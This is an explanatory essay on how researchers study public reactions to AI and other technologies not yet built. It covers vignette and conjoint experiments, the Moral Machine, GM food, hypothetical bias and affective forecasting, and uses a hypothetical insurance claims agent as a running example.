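# Experimental methods for studying how people will react to AI capabilities not yet built

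## What does it mean to experiment on a technology that does not exist?

Behavioural scientists usually learn how people respond to a technology by observing those who use it. A smaller group of researchers tries to learn this before the technology exists. They describe a future AI system to members of the public, or have a person secretly play its part, and record what the participants say and do. Some put the same questions to language models that imitate people, and others ask forecasters to predict the results. The work is meant for people who must make decisions before the system has users to observe, such as a regulator drafting a licensing rule or a company considering giving a department's work to software.

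Suppose an insurer expects to have an AI agent (a program that carries out a long task by itself) that can do a claims handler's whole job. When a customer claims for a burst pipe, the handler reads the claim, asks for photographs and invoices, checks the policy, decides what the company owes, and deals with the customer if they think it owes more. Engineers can measure the agent's accuracy once they have built it. The insurer would like to know sooner whether customers will accept a refusal from the agent, whether they will exaggerate their claims more when no human reads them, and how the current handlers will behave in the months before the agent arrives.

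### Easy to change, hard to foresee

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave the usual statement of this difficulty, which later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the motor car. In 1908, people could easily have changed the car's design or use, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Now anyone can see the harms, but so much else depends on the car that changing it is slow.

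Collingridge would probably have seen little value in experiments on future technologies, because he thought early prediction was hopeless and advised societies to make decisions they could cheaply reverse. Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without estimating how bad the mistakes will be, which is itself a prediction. He adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since an analyst in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could say about those of cars in general. That seems right, so a study of a future technology need only narrow the range of guesses about its consequences to be worth doing.

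Some effects of a new technology are easier to predict than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma has hampered regulators less than its strongest versions imply, partly because even new machines emit familiar pollutants whose effects scientists already understand. The article counts risks that depend heavily on people's social and political responses to an invention among the hard cases. The claims agent looks like one of these, because much of the harm or good it does will depend on how customers, staff and rival insurers respond to it.

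### The yeast and the tomato purée

Genetically modified (GM) food is the standard example of a public reaction that regulators and companies did not foresee. Derek Burke, who chaired the British committee that judged whether new foods were safe to sell, admitted in *Immoral maize?* (Burke and Grove-White, 1997) that its members had once expected "a grateful public" to accept whatever they said. Their first GM case was a baker's yeast carrying two genes from a similar yeast, a change that ordinary mating could have produced. In early 1990 the committee announced that it saw no problem. Newspapers joked about bionic bread, the Consumers' Association wanted labels on all such food, and nobody ever used the yeast. Industry was no better prepared. A writer in The Conversation remembers asking someone from Monsanto, in 1996 or 1997, why the company put up with so much abuse, and being told, "It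 never occurred to us that anybody would be interested in plant breeding."

The purée is the more instructive case because it sold for a while. From 1996, two supermarket chains stocked a clearly labelled GM tomato purée at a lower price by weight than ordinary purée, and Times Higher Education's *A puree genius at his work* reported that it outsold the ordinary kind in some stores. Robin Grove-White, who ran a research centre at Lancaster University, meanwhile warned of deep unease that was still mostly latent. Officials answered him by citing the purée's sales, which collapsed in the autumn of 1998.

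Survey data show the same turn against GM food, though support fell more than opposition grew. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reports that opponents rose from 39% to 53% of the "decided public" between 1996 and 1999, counting only people whose answers fitted one of three common patterns. Among everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters of all kinds fell from 32% to 21%. Gaskell also describes shops and shoppers reacting to each other. One small British chain dropped GM ingredients, its competitors followed to protect their position, and people in focus groups took this as confirmation that the food had been unsafe all along.

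According to *The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing from the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, the Lancaster researchers predicted in 1995 that serious trouble over public acceptance of GM food would come sooner or later. The programme had supported their work and so had an interest in saying this, but the government's chief scientist, who had no such stake, called their 1997 study of public attitudes "remarkably prescient" and wished he had read it earlier. Qualitative research with focus groups thus got the direction of public reaction right. But it didn't predict when the trouble would come or how serious it would be, and an official could dismiss it by pointing to purée sales.

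### Science fiction science

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025), published in *Nature* in August, proposes using experiments to study this kind of problem. Researchers would recruit people now, immerse them in controlled versions of a possible future, and measure what they think, feel and do. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon are behavioural scientists who had already studied how people want driverless cars to behave in unavoidable crashes. They acknowledge that others have done such experiments, but say the studies are scattered across disciplines with no common name or standards, and that experimenters avoid the subject because the validity of the work is so easy to attack.

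The established alternative is futures studies, which mostly collects expert judgement. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions, see a summary of one another's answers, and revise their own. Scenario writers describe several possible futures and often work backwards to the events that could lead to each. Both methods can cover decades and whole economies, which laboratory experiments cannot. But an expert who writes that "customers will resist automated refusals" is reporting a belief about customers, not an observation of how they behave. Rahwan and colleagues would use these scenarios as the basis for experiments, placing real people in a situation taken from the story.

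*How Science Fiction Can Save Us*, an essay for general readers in Nautilus, sketches an experiment that borrows from a Ted Chiang story about digital pets. A participant spends an hour teaching an AI creature words and solving puzzles with it, then learns that she has earned $20 and that the researchers are about to delete the creature. She can keep the $20 and let the creature be deleted, give up $10 to keep it running, or sell it for another $5 to a company with vague intentions. Other participants would face a different price, meet a creature that says it is afraid, or be told that 90% of people saved theirs.

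The *Nature* paper says that nobody yet knows how well these methods work. *Science Fiction Science*, a web page from Rahwan's own centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, makes a stronger claim. It lists examples of foresight already achieved, including a 2011 paper on the power of social media to mobilise people. That example is weak evidence of foresight, because social media were already in wide use by 2011.

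### What an experiment measures

In the insurer example, suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 people to read about a burst pipe and a refused claim. Half read that a human handler refused the claim, and half read that an AI agent did. The accounts are otherwise identical, and a computer decides at random which version each person reads. This random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, temper and past quarrels with insurers, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the one thing the researcher changed. Suppose 40% of the agent group would appeal, compared with 30% of the human group (all numbers in this example are invented). The 40% is a level. The gap of ten percentage points is a treatment effect, the difference in response that the change caused.

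The level of support a survey finds can easily shift with its wording and sample. In *Nanotechnology and the Public*, a review of early research on attitudes to the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, Flagg (2005) found one American survey in which 42% supported federal funding for nanotechnology and another in which 78% wanted the government at least moderately involved in funding. She warns against reading a trend into the two figures, since the surveys put different questions to different samples. An effect, measured as the difference between groups given different information, is more reliable because a clumsy wording or an odd sample often shifts both groups' answers the same way and cancels out in the comparison. One study in her review gave people different information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits, and their attitudes moved by 10% at most. That result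 is some evidence of how much such information can change attitudes, even if the starting level is unreliable.

Effects can also change over time. If customers appeal against the agent mainly because it is unfamiliar, the ten-point gap will shrink as they get used to it. The insurer also needs the level, 40%, to know how many people to keep on for appeals.

Researchers also distinguish attitudes, which people report, from behaviour, which requires them to give something up. Saying in a survey that one would save a digital pet expresses an attitude, while paying $10 to save it is behaviour. Behaviour is not always the better evidence, though the Whitehall officials thought it was. The purée sales they relied on were real purchases, but shoppers made them before the supermarkets had begun to turn against GM ingredients, so the figures could not show what the same shoppers would do afterwards.

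### Four kinds of study and a ladder

Researchers have four main ways to get a reaction to something that is not there.

Written scenarios are the cheapest method. In a vignette experiment, people read randomly varied descriptions and say how they would judge or act. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once, such as who decides a claim, how fast, and with what right of appeal, so that the researcher can separate the effect of each.

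Some experiments simulate the technology so that participants have something to interact with, such as a mock-up app. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of a machine that the participant believes is automatic.

Simulated respondents replace the human participants. Each is a language model prompted to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. Researchers can collect thousands of answers cheaply this way, but it is unclear whether those answers resemble what real people would say.

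Prediction tasks ask experts, forecasters or lay people to estimate how other people will respond. The estimate is usually a number, so researchers can check it against what those other people later do.

Rahwan and colleagues focus mostly on scenarios and acting-out. They say AI bots may sometimes replace human participants, chiefly in studies of social dynamics too large for a laboratory. They rank the methods that do use human participants by fidelity, meaning how closely the experience resembles the future it depicts. The right-hand column below applies this ranking to the claims agent.

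| What the participant gets | Example from Rahwan and colleagues | A claims-agent version |
|---|---|---|
| A text description | Survey question on the risks of nanotechnology | A paragraph about a refused claim |
| A visual aid | Pictures of a driverless car's dilemma | Screenshots of the agent's decision |
| Virtual or augmented reality | The same dilemma from inside a virtual car | A virtual flooded kitchen and a talking agent |
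| A physical simulation of one situation | Taking orders from a robot boss | A live call in which a hidden person plays the agent |
| A full physical environment | A simulated Mars base in the desert | A staffed mock insurance office, run for weeks |

More realistic methods leave participants less to imagine. Someone who reads only "an AI agent refused your claim" has to imagine the agent's voice, its manner and whether they could argue back, and may well take these from a film, so two participants end up answering questions about different machines. Even a crude mock-up reduces this problem. One study in the paper gave people a phone app presented as carrying the recommendations of an AI master chocolatier. The robot boss was more realistic still. It blinked and moved its neck automatically, while experimenters watching by camera controlled its decisions and replies.

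More vivid simulations have drawbacks besides their expense. They depict the experimenter's own idea of the future, and Rahwan and colleagues worry that they may produce demand effects, changes in behaviour that come from participants guessing what the researcher hopes to find. For some technologies, such as drugs to enhance the mind, a written description may be the only option.

### Three ways to be wrong about the future

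The findings of an ordinary experiment are most accurate on the day it ends and become less accurate as the world changes. Findings about a future technology have no real behaviour to match when the experiment ends, and they become accurate only if the world grows to resemble the laboratory. Prospective validity is the degree to which a result obtained now will match behaviour once the technology exists. Rahwan and colleagues see three threats to it.

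One problem is that people often mispredict their own feelings, even about situations they know well. A customer who calmly accepts an imaginary refusal may be furious about a real one when water is coming through the ceiling.

The technology may also turn out very different from its description, as nanotechnology did. In 2004 researchers telephoned 1,536 Americans and asked them to choose the most important of five possible benefits of nanotechnology and the most important of five risks to avoid. *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) reports the results and praises the respondents' grasp of the subject. It was published by the Foresight Institute, which existed to educate the public about nanotechnology. Among the benefits, 57% chose medical advances, 11% chose improved human physical and mental abilities, and 4%, the smallest share, chose cheaper, longer-lasting consumer products.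 Among the risks, 32% chose loss of privacy to surveillance, 19% chose nanoparticles building up in the body, and 12% chose the uncontrolled spread of self-replicating nanobots.

The nanotechnology that arrived was mostly more mundane. Flagg found nanomaterials in tennis rackets, ski wax and sunscreen as early as 2005, and a later report in Fortune describes them spreading through things people buy, eat and wear without a public argument like the one over GM food. Tiwari and Wang (2025) still judge the technology underused in public-facing applications. Rahwan and colleagues conclude that questions about nanotechnology and enhanced minds had low prospective validity. The question about particles proved more relevant, since scientists did go on to ask what such materials do to people exposed to them. Fewer than half of the public had heard of nanotechnology and only about a fifth could offer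 any definition, so most respondents were reacting to the interviewer's description and can hardly be blamed for an error that was already in the questionnaire.

A study of the claims agent could fail in the same way. Researchers might describe a system that sends a refusal letter, and the insurer might deploy one that telephones, explains the policy wording and offers a settlement. A more realistic simulation would not help, because it would still simulate the wrong agent. Rahwan and colleagues concede that most of their remedies deal with participants' ability to imagine their own reactions. To reduce the risk of misjudging the technology itself, they mainly recommend choosing less uncertain topics, such as devices that already exist as prototypes.

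Finally, society may have changed by the time the technology arrives. The COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots, and earlier studies could not have accounted for that change. In the insurer's case, customers may by then have AI agents of their own. A participant who reads a refusal letter in a laboratory today has to decide whether an appeal is worth an evening of her time, but a future customer whose agent can file one in seconds may not even read the letter.

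## What can people's answers to written scenarios show?

Many experiments on future technologies consist of a page of text and a few questions. Participants' answers depend on the technology, but also on what the page leaves out, how vividly the writer tells the story and which answers the researcher lets people give.

### Building a vignette experiment

A researcher working for the insurer would start from the decision the insurer has to make. If it needs to know how many people to keep on to handle appeals, the scenario should end by asking whether the reader would appeal, not whether the reader trusts AI. She then writes the story of the burst pipe and the refused claim, and varies only the detail she wants to test.

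It is hard to vary only whether an AI agent or a person handles the claim, because readers infer details that the scenario leaves out. Many who read that an AI agent refused the claim will assume that it decided in seconds, that nobody can overrule it and that the insurer bought it to save money. If they appeal more often than people who read about a human handler, any of these assumptions could be the reason. The researcher can block the first two by stating in both versions that the decision took three days and that a manager can reverse it. But then she is testing reactions to a slow, closely supervised agent, which may not be the kind the insurer plans to buy.

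After the main question, researchers usually ask an easy question about the story to catch people who did not read it. Then they compare the randomly assigned groups. In the invented example of 1,000 readers, the gap in appeals was ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. That is a wide range for anyone planning an appeals desk, and halving its width would take about four times as many participants.

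An ordinary survey has no random assignment. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans. People who trusted the government more supported AI regulation more strongly, and people who trusted AI companies more supported it less. Nobody had varied people's trust, and something else about them may explain both their trust and their views on regulation, so a government can't conclude that earning more trust would increase support for regulation.

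### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

The best-known vignette experiments on a future machine concern a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or some pedestrians. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six of them, run online between June and November 2015. The participants were Americans paid 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The researchers discarded answers from participants who failed an easy question about the story, typically about 10%.

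In the first study, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The next study, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number who would be saved. So far, people seem to be applying a simple rule that the car should minimize deaths.

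They did not want to own such a car, though. In another of the studies, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member. They rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, even with a relative on board, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, against 50 for a car that would protect its passengers at all costs. The last study, of 393 people, suggests that a law would not solve the problem. Their median likelihood of buying was 59 without government regulation of the car's choices and 21 with it.

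Bonnefon and colleagues concluded from this that if self-driving cars prevent most accidents, a law that makes them self-sacrificing could cause more deaths than it prevents, because people would put off buying them. This argument depends on the measured gap being about the right size, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. People sometimes buy things they have said they would not. Participants also answered about both kinds of car in one sitting, which made the contrast hard to miss and may have widened the gap. And they judged each car by a single gruesome scene, whereas a buyer also thinks about price, parking and the car's safety record.

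The direction of the gap is better supported, because it also appeared with a different method. In a further study, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming the car, once for how moral each programme was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and once for how likely they were to buy it. The self-sacrificing programme got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for likelihood of buying. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last.

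### Varying many features at once

Vignette experiments become unwieldy as the number of features grows. Three features with two values each make eight versions of the story, and ten make 1,024, each needing its own readers. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't need readers for every version. The researcher lists the features and their possible values, and a computer creates two offers by choosing a value for each feature at random. The participant picks one of the two, then does the same with several new pairs. Any particular pair may appear only once in the study, but each value of each feature appears thousands of times, combined with many different values of the other features.

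For the claims agent, the features might be who pays when the agent makes a mistake, what happens to the current staff, and whether a customer can reach a human. Participants would choose between two insurers that differ on these points.

The usual summary of the results is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability that people choose an offer when one feature changes, averaged over everything else on the page:

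$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{z} \big[\Pr(\text{chosen} \mid t_1, z) - \Pr(\text{chosen} \mid t_0, z)\big]\; p(z)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the two values of the feature, for instance "a human is reachable" and "no human is reachable". The letter $z$ stands for one combination of the offer's other features and all the features of its rival. The weight $p(z)$ is how often that combination comes up in the study.

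The table applies this to the claims agent, using only invented numbers. Each percentage is how often people chose that offer over a randomly drawn rival, so it already averages over rivals.

| Who pays for the agent's mistakes | Current staff | Chosen if a human is reachable | Chosen if not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer | Retrained | 71% | 55% | 16 points |
| The insurer | Laid off | 65% | 49% | 16 points |
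| The software supplier, whom the customer must pursue | Retrained | 63% | 23% | 40 points |
| The software supplier, whom the customer must pursue | Laid off | 57% | 17% | 40 points |

If the four rows come up equally often, the AMCE of a reachable human is the average of the last column, 28 points. The same calculation gives 20 points for having the insurer pay and 6 points for retraining the staff. In a real study, the researcher doesn't need the separate rows, because the computer draws the features independently. The researcher can subtract the percentage of offers chosen without a reachable human (36%) from the percentage chosen with one (64%).

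The effect of a reachable human is 40 points when the customer would otherwise have to chase a software company for compensation, but 16 when the insurer pays. The insurer would want to know this, and the average of 28 hides it. The average also depends on the researcher's mix of offers. If a new law made nine insurers in ten pay for their agents' mistakes, and the percentages in the table stayed the same, the effect in that market would be about 18 points. So even in a well-run conjoint experiment, the weights $p(z)$ are a guess about the future.

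An AMCE is an average, so it also doesn't show how many people share a preference. The 6 points for retraining could mean that nearly everyone cares slightly about the staff, or that a few people choose based only on retraining while the rest ignore it. A union organiser would draw different conclusions from these two cases.

### Forty million imaginary crashes

The largest conjoint experiment on a future technology is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed each visitor pictures of 13 unavoidable accidents and asked them to click on the outcome they preferred. In one, a car with failed brakes can either stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The accidents varied nine factors, including the number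 of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Because one side had to die, they must have saved the young about three times out of four. Players' own age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to these preferences and never reversed one, but countries fell into three groups with noticeably different priorities.

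Awad and colleagues compared these results with the ethical rules a German government commission issued in 2017, which forbid cars from discriminating by age. They advised policymakers who follow the German rule to expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. They based this forecast only on how people chose between pictures.

Critics have objected that no real crash looks like these dilemmas. Real drivers rarely face exactly two options, each certain to kill someone, and a car's sensors may not be able to tell an executive from a homeless person. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes the use of such dilemmas for self-driving cars as perhaps the most common misuse of a philosophical thought experiment in AI.

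*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), by the Moral Machine's creators, accepts that real accidents offer more options and involve many more factors than the scenarios do, but argues that realistic crashes would make it hard to tell which factor had changed people's answers. This is the usual defence of a laboratory experiment. It is sound if the aim is to learn which considerations people weigh, but weaker if the aim is to predict how they will react to a realistic crash, where all the missing factors are present. The creators also answer that somebody must decide what the car should do in a dilemma, however rare dilemmas are.

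The third and most interesting answer, which one of the researchers gave to the news service Inside Science, is that the same trade-offs emerge over millions of ordinary journeys. A car that gives cyclists more room may drive closer to oncoming lorries, and over enough journeys this choice will shift deaths from cyclists to passengers. The researchers call this the statistical trolley problem. It shows that the topic matters even if no car ever faces the dilemma in the picture, but not that people's choices in that dilemma predict what they would choose in ordinary driving. Someone who would save a child rather than a pensioner from certain death has not said how many extra centimetres a car should give a school group if doing so adds a tiny risk for the passenger. Bonnefon and colleagues had conceded a similar point about their own vignettes, which left out uncertainty.

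*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) raises an objection that is easier to test, which is that the Moral Machine has no option for treating people equally. Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 American and British adults directly how cars should behave, after excluding more than a fifth of the original sample for failing attention checks. Half had to choose between two groups, and their answers matched the Moral Machine's results. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally, and on most questions the majority did so. For example, 87.7% saved women over men when they had to choose, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, which on its face removes the Moral Machine's most controversial finding.

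Awad and colleagues replied to Bigman and Gray that the wording may have influenced the answers. The first two options described the car as killing one group to save another, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It would be as accurate to describe the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, and fewer people might then choose it. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study. Between 85% and 93% of answers still favored equal treatment on gender, fitness and social status, but its share fell by 16 points or more on half of the questions.

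The reply also included unpublished data. After the 13 crash scenarios, 585,531 players had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the middle position meaning "not at all". Most still favoured the young, but on social status they switched to treating rich and poor equally, though their earlier choices had favoured the rich. This evidence supports the Moral Machine's finding on age, but less strongly than the number of players suggests, because they had all just spent several minutes choosing whom to kill, and each slider started at a position that the website had estimated from those choices.

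So a policymaker who asks whether the public wants cars to favour children will get opposite answers from two well-run studies. Awad and colleagues allow that people may have no settled preference for either method to find, only "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If so, a larger sample will not help, because the public's view will form later, perhaps in response to a single crash, and will depend on how people first hear about it.

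### What readers add to the page

A short vignette leaves out most details of the future it describes, and readers fill them in without telling anyone what they assumed. An experiment on conscious AI gives a rare glimpse of this. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined an AI system with subjective experience as one that perceives things and has feelings, such as pleasure or pain, from its own point of view. Respondents imagined that they worked at a technology company ten years in the future and had come to believe that its largest AI model had such experience. They then rated how far they would support or oppose the project.

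One group read nothing more. Another read that the company had no safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, and a third group read that it had them. Among the public, 21% supported the project without safeguards and 48% with them, compared with 22% and 56% of AI researchers. Across both samples, support differed by about one point on a five-point scale, which is large for a change of one sentence.

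In the group that read nothing about safeguards, support was 42% among the public and 54% among researchers, and a test across both samples found no difference from the group that had read that safeguards existed. Perhaps people assumed that a company in that position would have them. Or perhaps it did not occur to readers that the model might suffer unless the words "no safeguards" raised the possibility. Dreksler and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations, but a follow-up question about what readers had assumed could have done so. Until someone asks that question, a developer should not read the 42% as support for the project as described, because some of those readers may have been supporting a more careful project that they had imagined.

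Most respondents also doubted the scenario's premise. Asked elsewhere in the survey how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, the public gave a median of 30% and the researchers 25%. People can answer sensibly about things they think improbable. But the employee in the story has come to believe in the model's experience for some reason, and that reason might affect how she feels about the project. It could be anything from a scientific test to the model's own pleading.

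Rahwan and colleagues warn that some readers fill in a scenario's missing details from science fiction, but it is hard to know in advance which stories will influence them. Films tend to show machines that would coldly sacrifice a person for the greater good. Participants in the first car study, however, thought real cars would probably do less to minimise deaths than they should. A researcher who had guessed at the influence of films and corrected for it would have made the data worse.

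Rahwan and colleagues recommend supplying as much context as possible. For the claims agent, this could mean describing how it sounds, how long it takes, what it gets wrong and who is responsible for it. That should help readers imagine the agent more similarly, but research on vivid storytelling suggests that detail can also change their answers.

### Putting the reader in the story

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an unusually vivid scenario format, in which participants help to write a story about their own lives. The stories dealt with science funding and attacks on satellites, not AI, but the method would work for any future event. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. A language model uses the answers to write an opening in which the event begins to affect that person, and plans how the consequences might unfold. The participant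 then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

The two experiments had 1,007 and 894 participants. In the first, some participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to the grants that train doctors. In the second, some wrote about a day disrupted by a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group in each experiment read a story by experts on the same general topic. Another used the same writing system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or finding that sounds had turned into colours. Everyone then said how close the risk felt to their own life and what they thought of the relevant policies.

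The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means the average co-writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the experts' story.

| Effect of co-writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading the experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
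| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading the experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed attitudes to satellite security far more than attitudes to science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology predicted people's views on it better, though still weakly. Their explanation also fits a result from the science experiment, where attitudes shifted among people who said they knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest.

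This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the experiments differed in other ways. The first measured attitudes with two questions and the second with seven. The experts' story on satellites was a NATO workshop's account of the damage an attack would do. Their story on science funding was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, while the co-writers described a loss. The 0.16 therefore combines the effects of personal writing and a different plot. Participants also answered straight after the task, so nobody knows whether either effect would last a week.

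Even so, an effect of 0.54 from changing how the story is told is a problem for anyone who uses vignettes to predict public opinion. If one team tested satellite policy with the experts' story and another used personal stories, they would report quite different levels of support, even if both did their work properly. Answers about the claims agent are likely to vary in the same way, since few customers can have a settled opinion about something they have never encountered, and many will make one up when the researcher asks. Dreksler and colleagues similarly warn that people's answers about conscious AI may be unstable because they have thought so little about the subject.

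The vivid version may better simulate the experience of a customer with water coming through the ceiling. But most policyholders will not have a claim refused in any given year. They will learn about the agent from a line in a renewal letter or a newspaper story about somebody else, and for them a dry paragraph may be the better simulation. The experiment measures how much people's answers to the two versions differ. Researchers can learn which version better predicts real reactions only after people encounter the agent, and the answer may differ between people whose claims are refused and those who only read about it.

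Extra detail also gives readers more to disbelieve. In the science stories, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints. Of the substantive complaints about the satellite stories, 37% were about implausibility, and one person found the plot "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some people got so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Similarly, a participant in a claims study might write about her ruined carpet and forget that an AI agent was involved.

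A researcher can at least find out how much the way a scenario is told affects people's answers, by varying it at random along with everything else. Some participants would get the dry paragraph about the refused claim, some a detailed story about a stranger, and some a story about their own home. If the appeal rate is about ten points higher against the agent than against the human in all three versions, the insurer can put some trust in that figure. If the gap ranges from two points to twenty (again, invented numbers), the insurer should plan for the whole range. Asking the same people again a month later, without the story, would show how much of their reaction had come from the story.

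## Do people do what they say they would do?

A customer may give the same answer to every version of a story and still behave differently when the situation is real. Researchers can't check what people say they would do with the claims agent until it exists, but they can compare what people say about yogurt, vaccines and job applicants with what they then do. Answers about a future machine are unlikely to be more accurate than answers about these familiar things.

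### What people say they would pay

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Economists have mostly measured it by dividing the amount people say they would pay by the amount they actually pay. A ratio of 2 means people said they would pay twice as much as they did.

Buyers like to name a low price, so researchers often use a lottery to find out what someone would really pay. A participant names the most she would pay for a juicer, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy the juicer at the drawn price. Otherwise she can't buy it. Her best strategy is to name her true maximum, because a higher figure could make her buy the juicer for more than it is worth to her, and a lower one could stop her from buying it at a price she would accept.

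In 2001 the economists List and Gallet estimated that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies, keeping only those that asked for real and hypothetical payments in the same way. The mean ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35. The ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.08, so a few very large overstatements pulled up the mean. The bias also grew with the amount people said they would pay. Their model predicts almost no bias at $10 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50.

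Later reviews disagree about how much people typically overstate what they would pay. Kanya et al. (2019) found that stated payments averaged 3.2 times real ones, with a range from 0.7 to 11.8. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which used 462 observations from 87 studies, put the factor at two. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found the lowest figure, an average overstatement of 21%, probably partly because it left out public goods, such as environmental protection, for which List and Gallet had found more bias.

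Schmidt and Bijmolt also found no more bias for innovations than for established products. This result may not extend to technology that hasn't been built, because their analysis required real payments and so included only innovations that already existed in a form someone could sell. The bias was larger for specialty goods, which buyers take great trouble to compare. Direct questions overstated payments for these by 28%, against 9% for everyday goods. Conjoint questions, which infer a price from choices between products, overstated payments by about ten percentage points more in both cases.

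Murphy and colleagues had found less bias when people made choices than when they stated an amount. The two analyses are hard to compare because a plain "would you buy this for $20?" counts as a choice in one and as a direct question in the other. An insurer can't simply take a format or a correction factor from this literature and apply it to the claims agent.

### Intending and doing

The insurer mostly wants to know about actions, such as appealing. Psychologists have studied the gap between intention and behaviour mainly in health, such as exercise and cancer screening. Sheeran (2002), in *Intention–Behavior Relations*, found that intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour. Typically, 47% of people who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act acted anyway.

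Those figures compare different people. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that changed people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If an insurer rewords its refusals and fewer people say they would appeal, it should therefore expect a smaller drop in actual appeals.

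*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that compared predictions from conjoint-style experiments with real decisions, for example about vaccination. The experiments correctly predicted the decisions of 89% of the people who accepted what they were offered, but only 52% of those who declined. The 52% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 72%.

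Suppose these rates applied to 200 patients, half of whom accept a vaccine. The experiment would predict 137 acceptances instead of the actual 100. It would be right about 83% of the refusals it predicted, but only 65% of the acceptances. Here, as in Sheeran's review, a "no" is a more reliable prediction than a "yes". If appeals work the same way, many of the 40% of readers who say they would appeal against the agent will never fill in the form.

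### Imagining how it will feel

People may also misjudge the feelings that would drive them to act. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked university staff how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure, a permanent academic post. The staff expected that being refused would make them much less happy for years. Yet people who had already been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had received it.

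Wilson and Gilbert use the term "impact bias" for this tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long one will react. They attribute it mainly to two mistakes. People concentrate on the event and forget everything else that will fill their days, and they don't foresee how quickly they will explain a disappointment away. A vignette encourages the first mistake because it gives the reader nothing to think about except the refused claim.

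Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that the wording of the questions had produced much of the apparent error in people's predictions of their feelings. Researchers often asked people how they would feel about an event, and later asked how they felt in general. Someone can correctly predict that she will be miserable about an election and still be in a good mood overall when asked. When both questions were about the event, people no longer overestimated the strength of their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that this overestimation also appears in many studies without the ambiguity.

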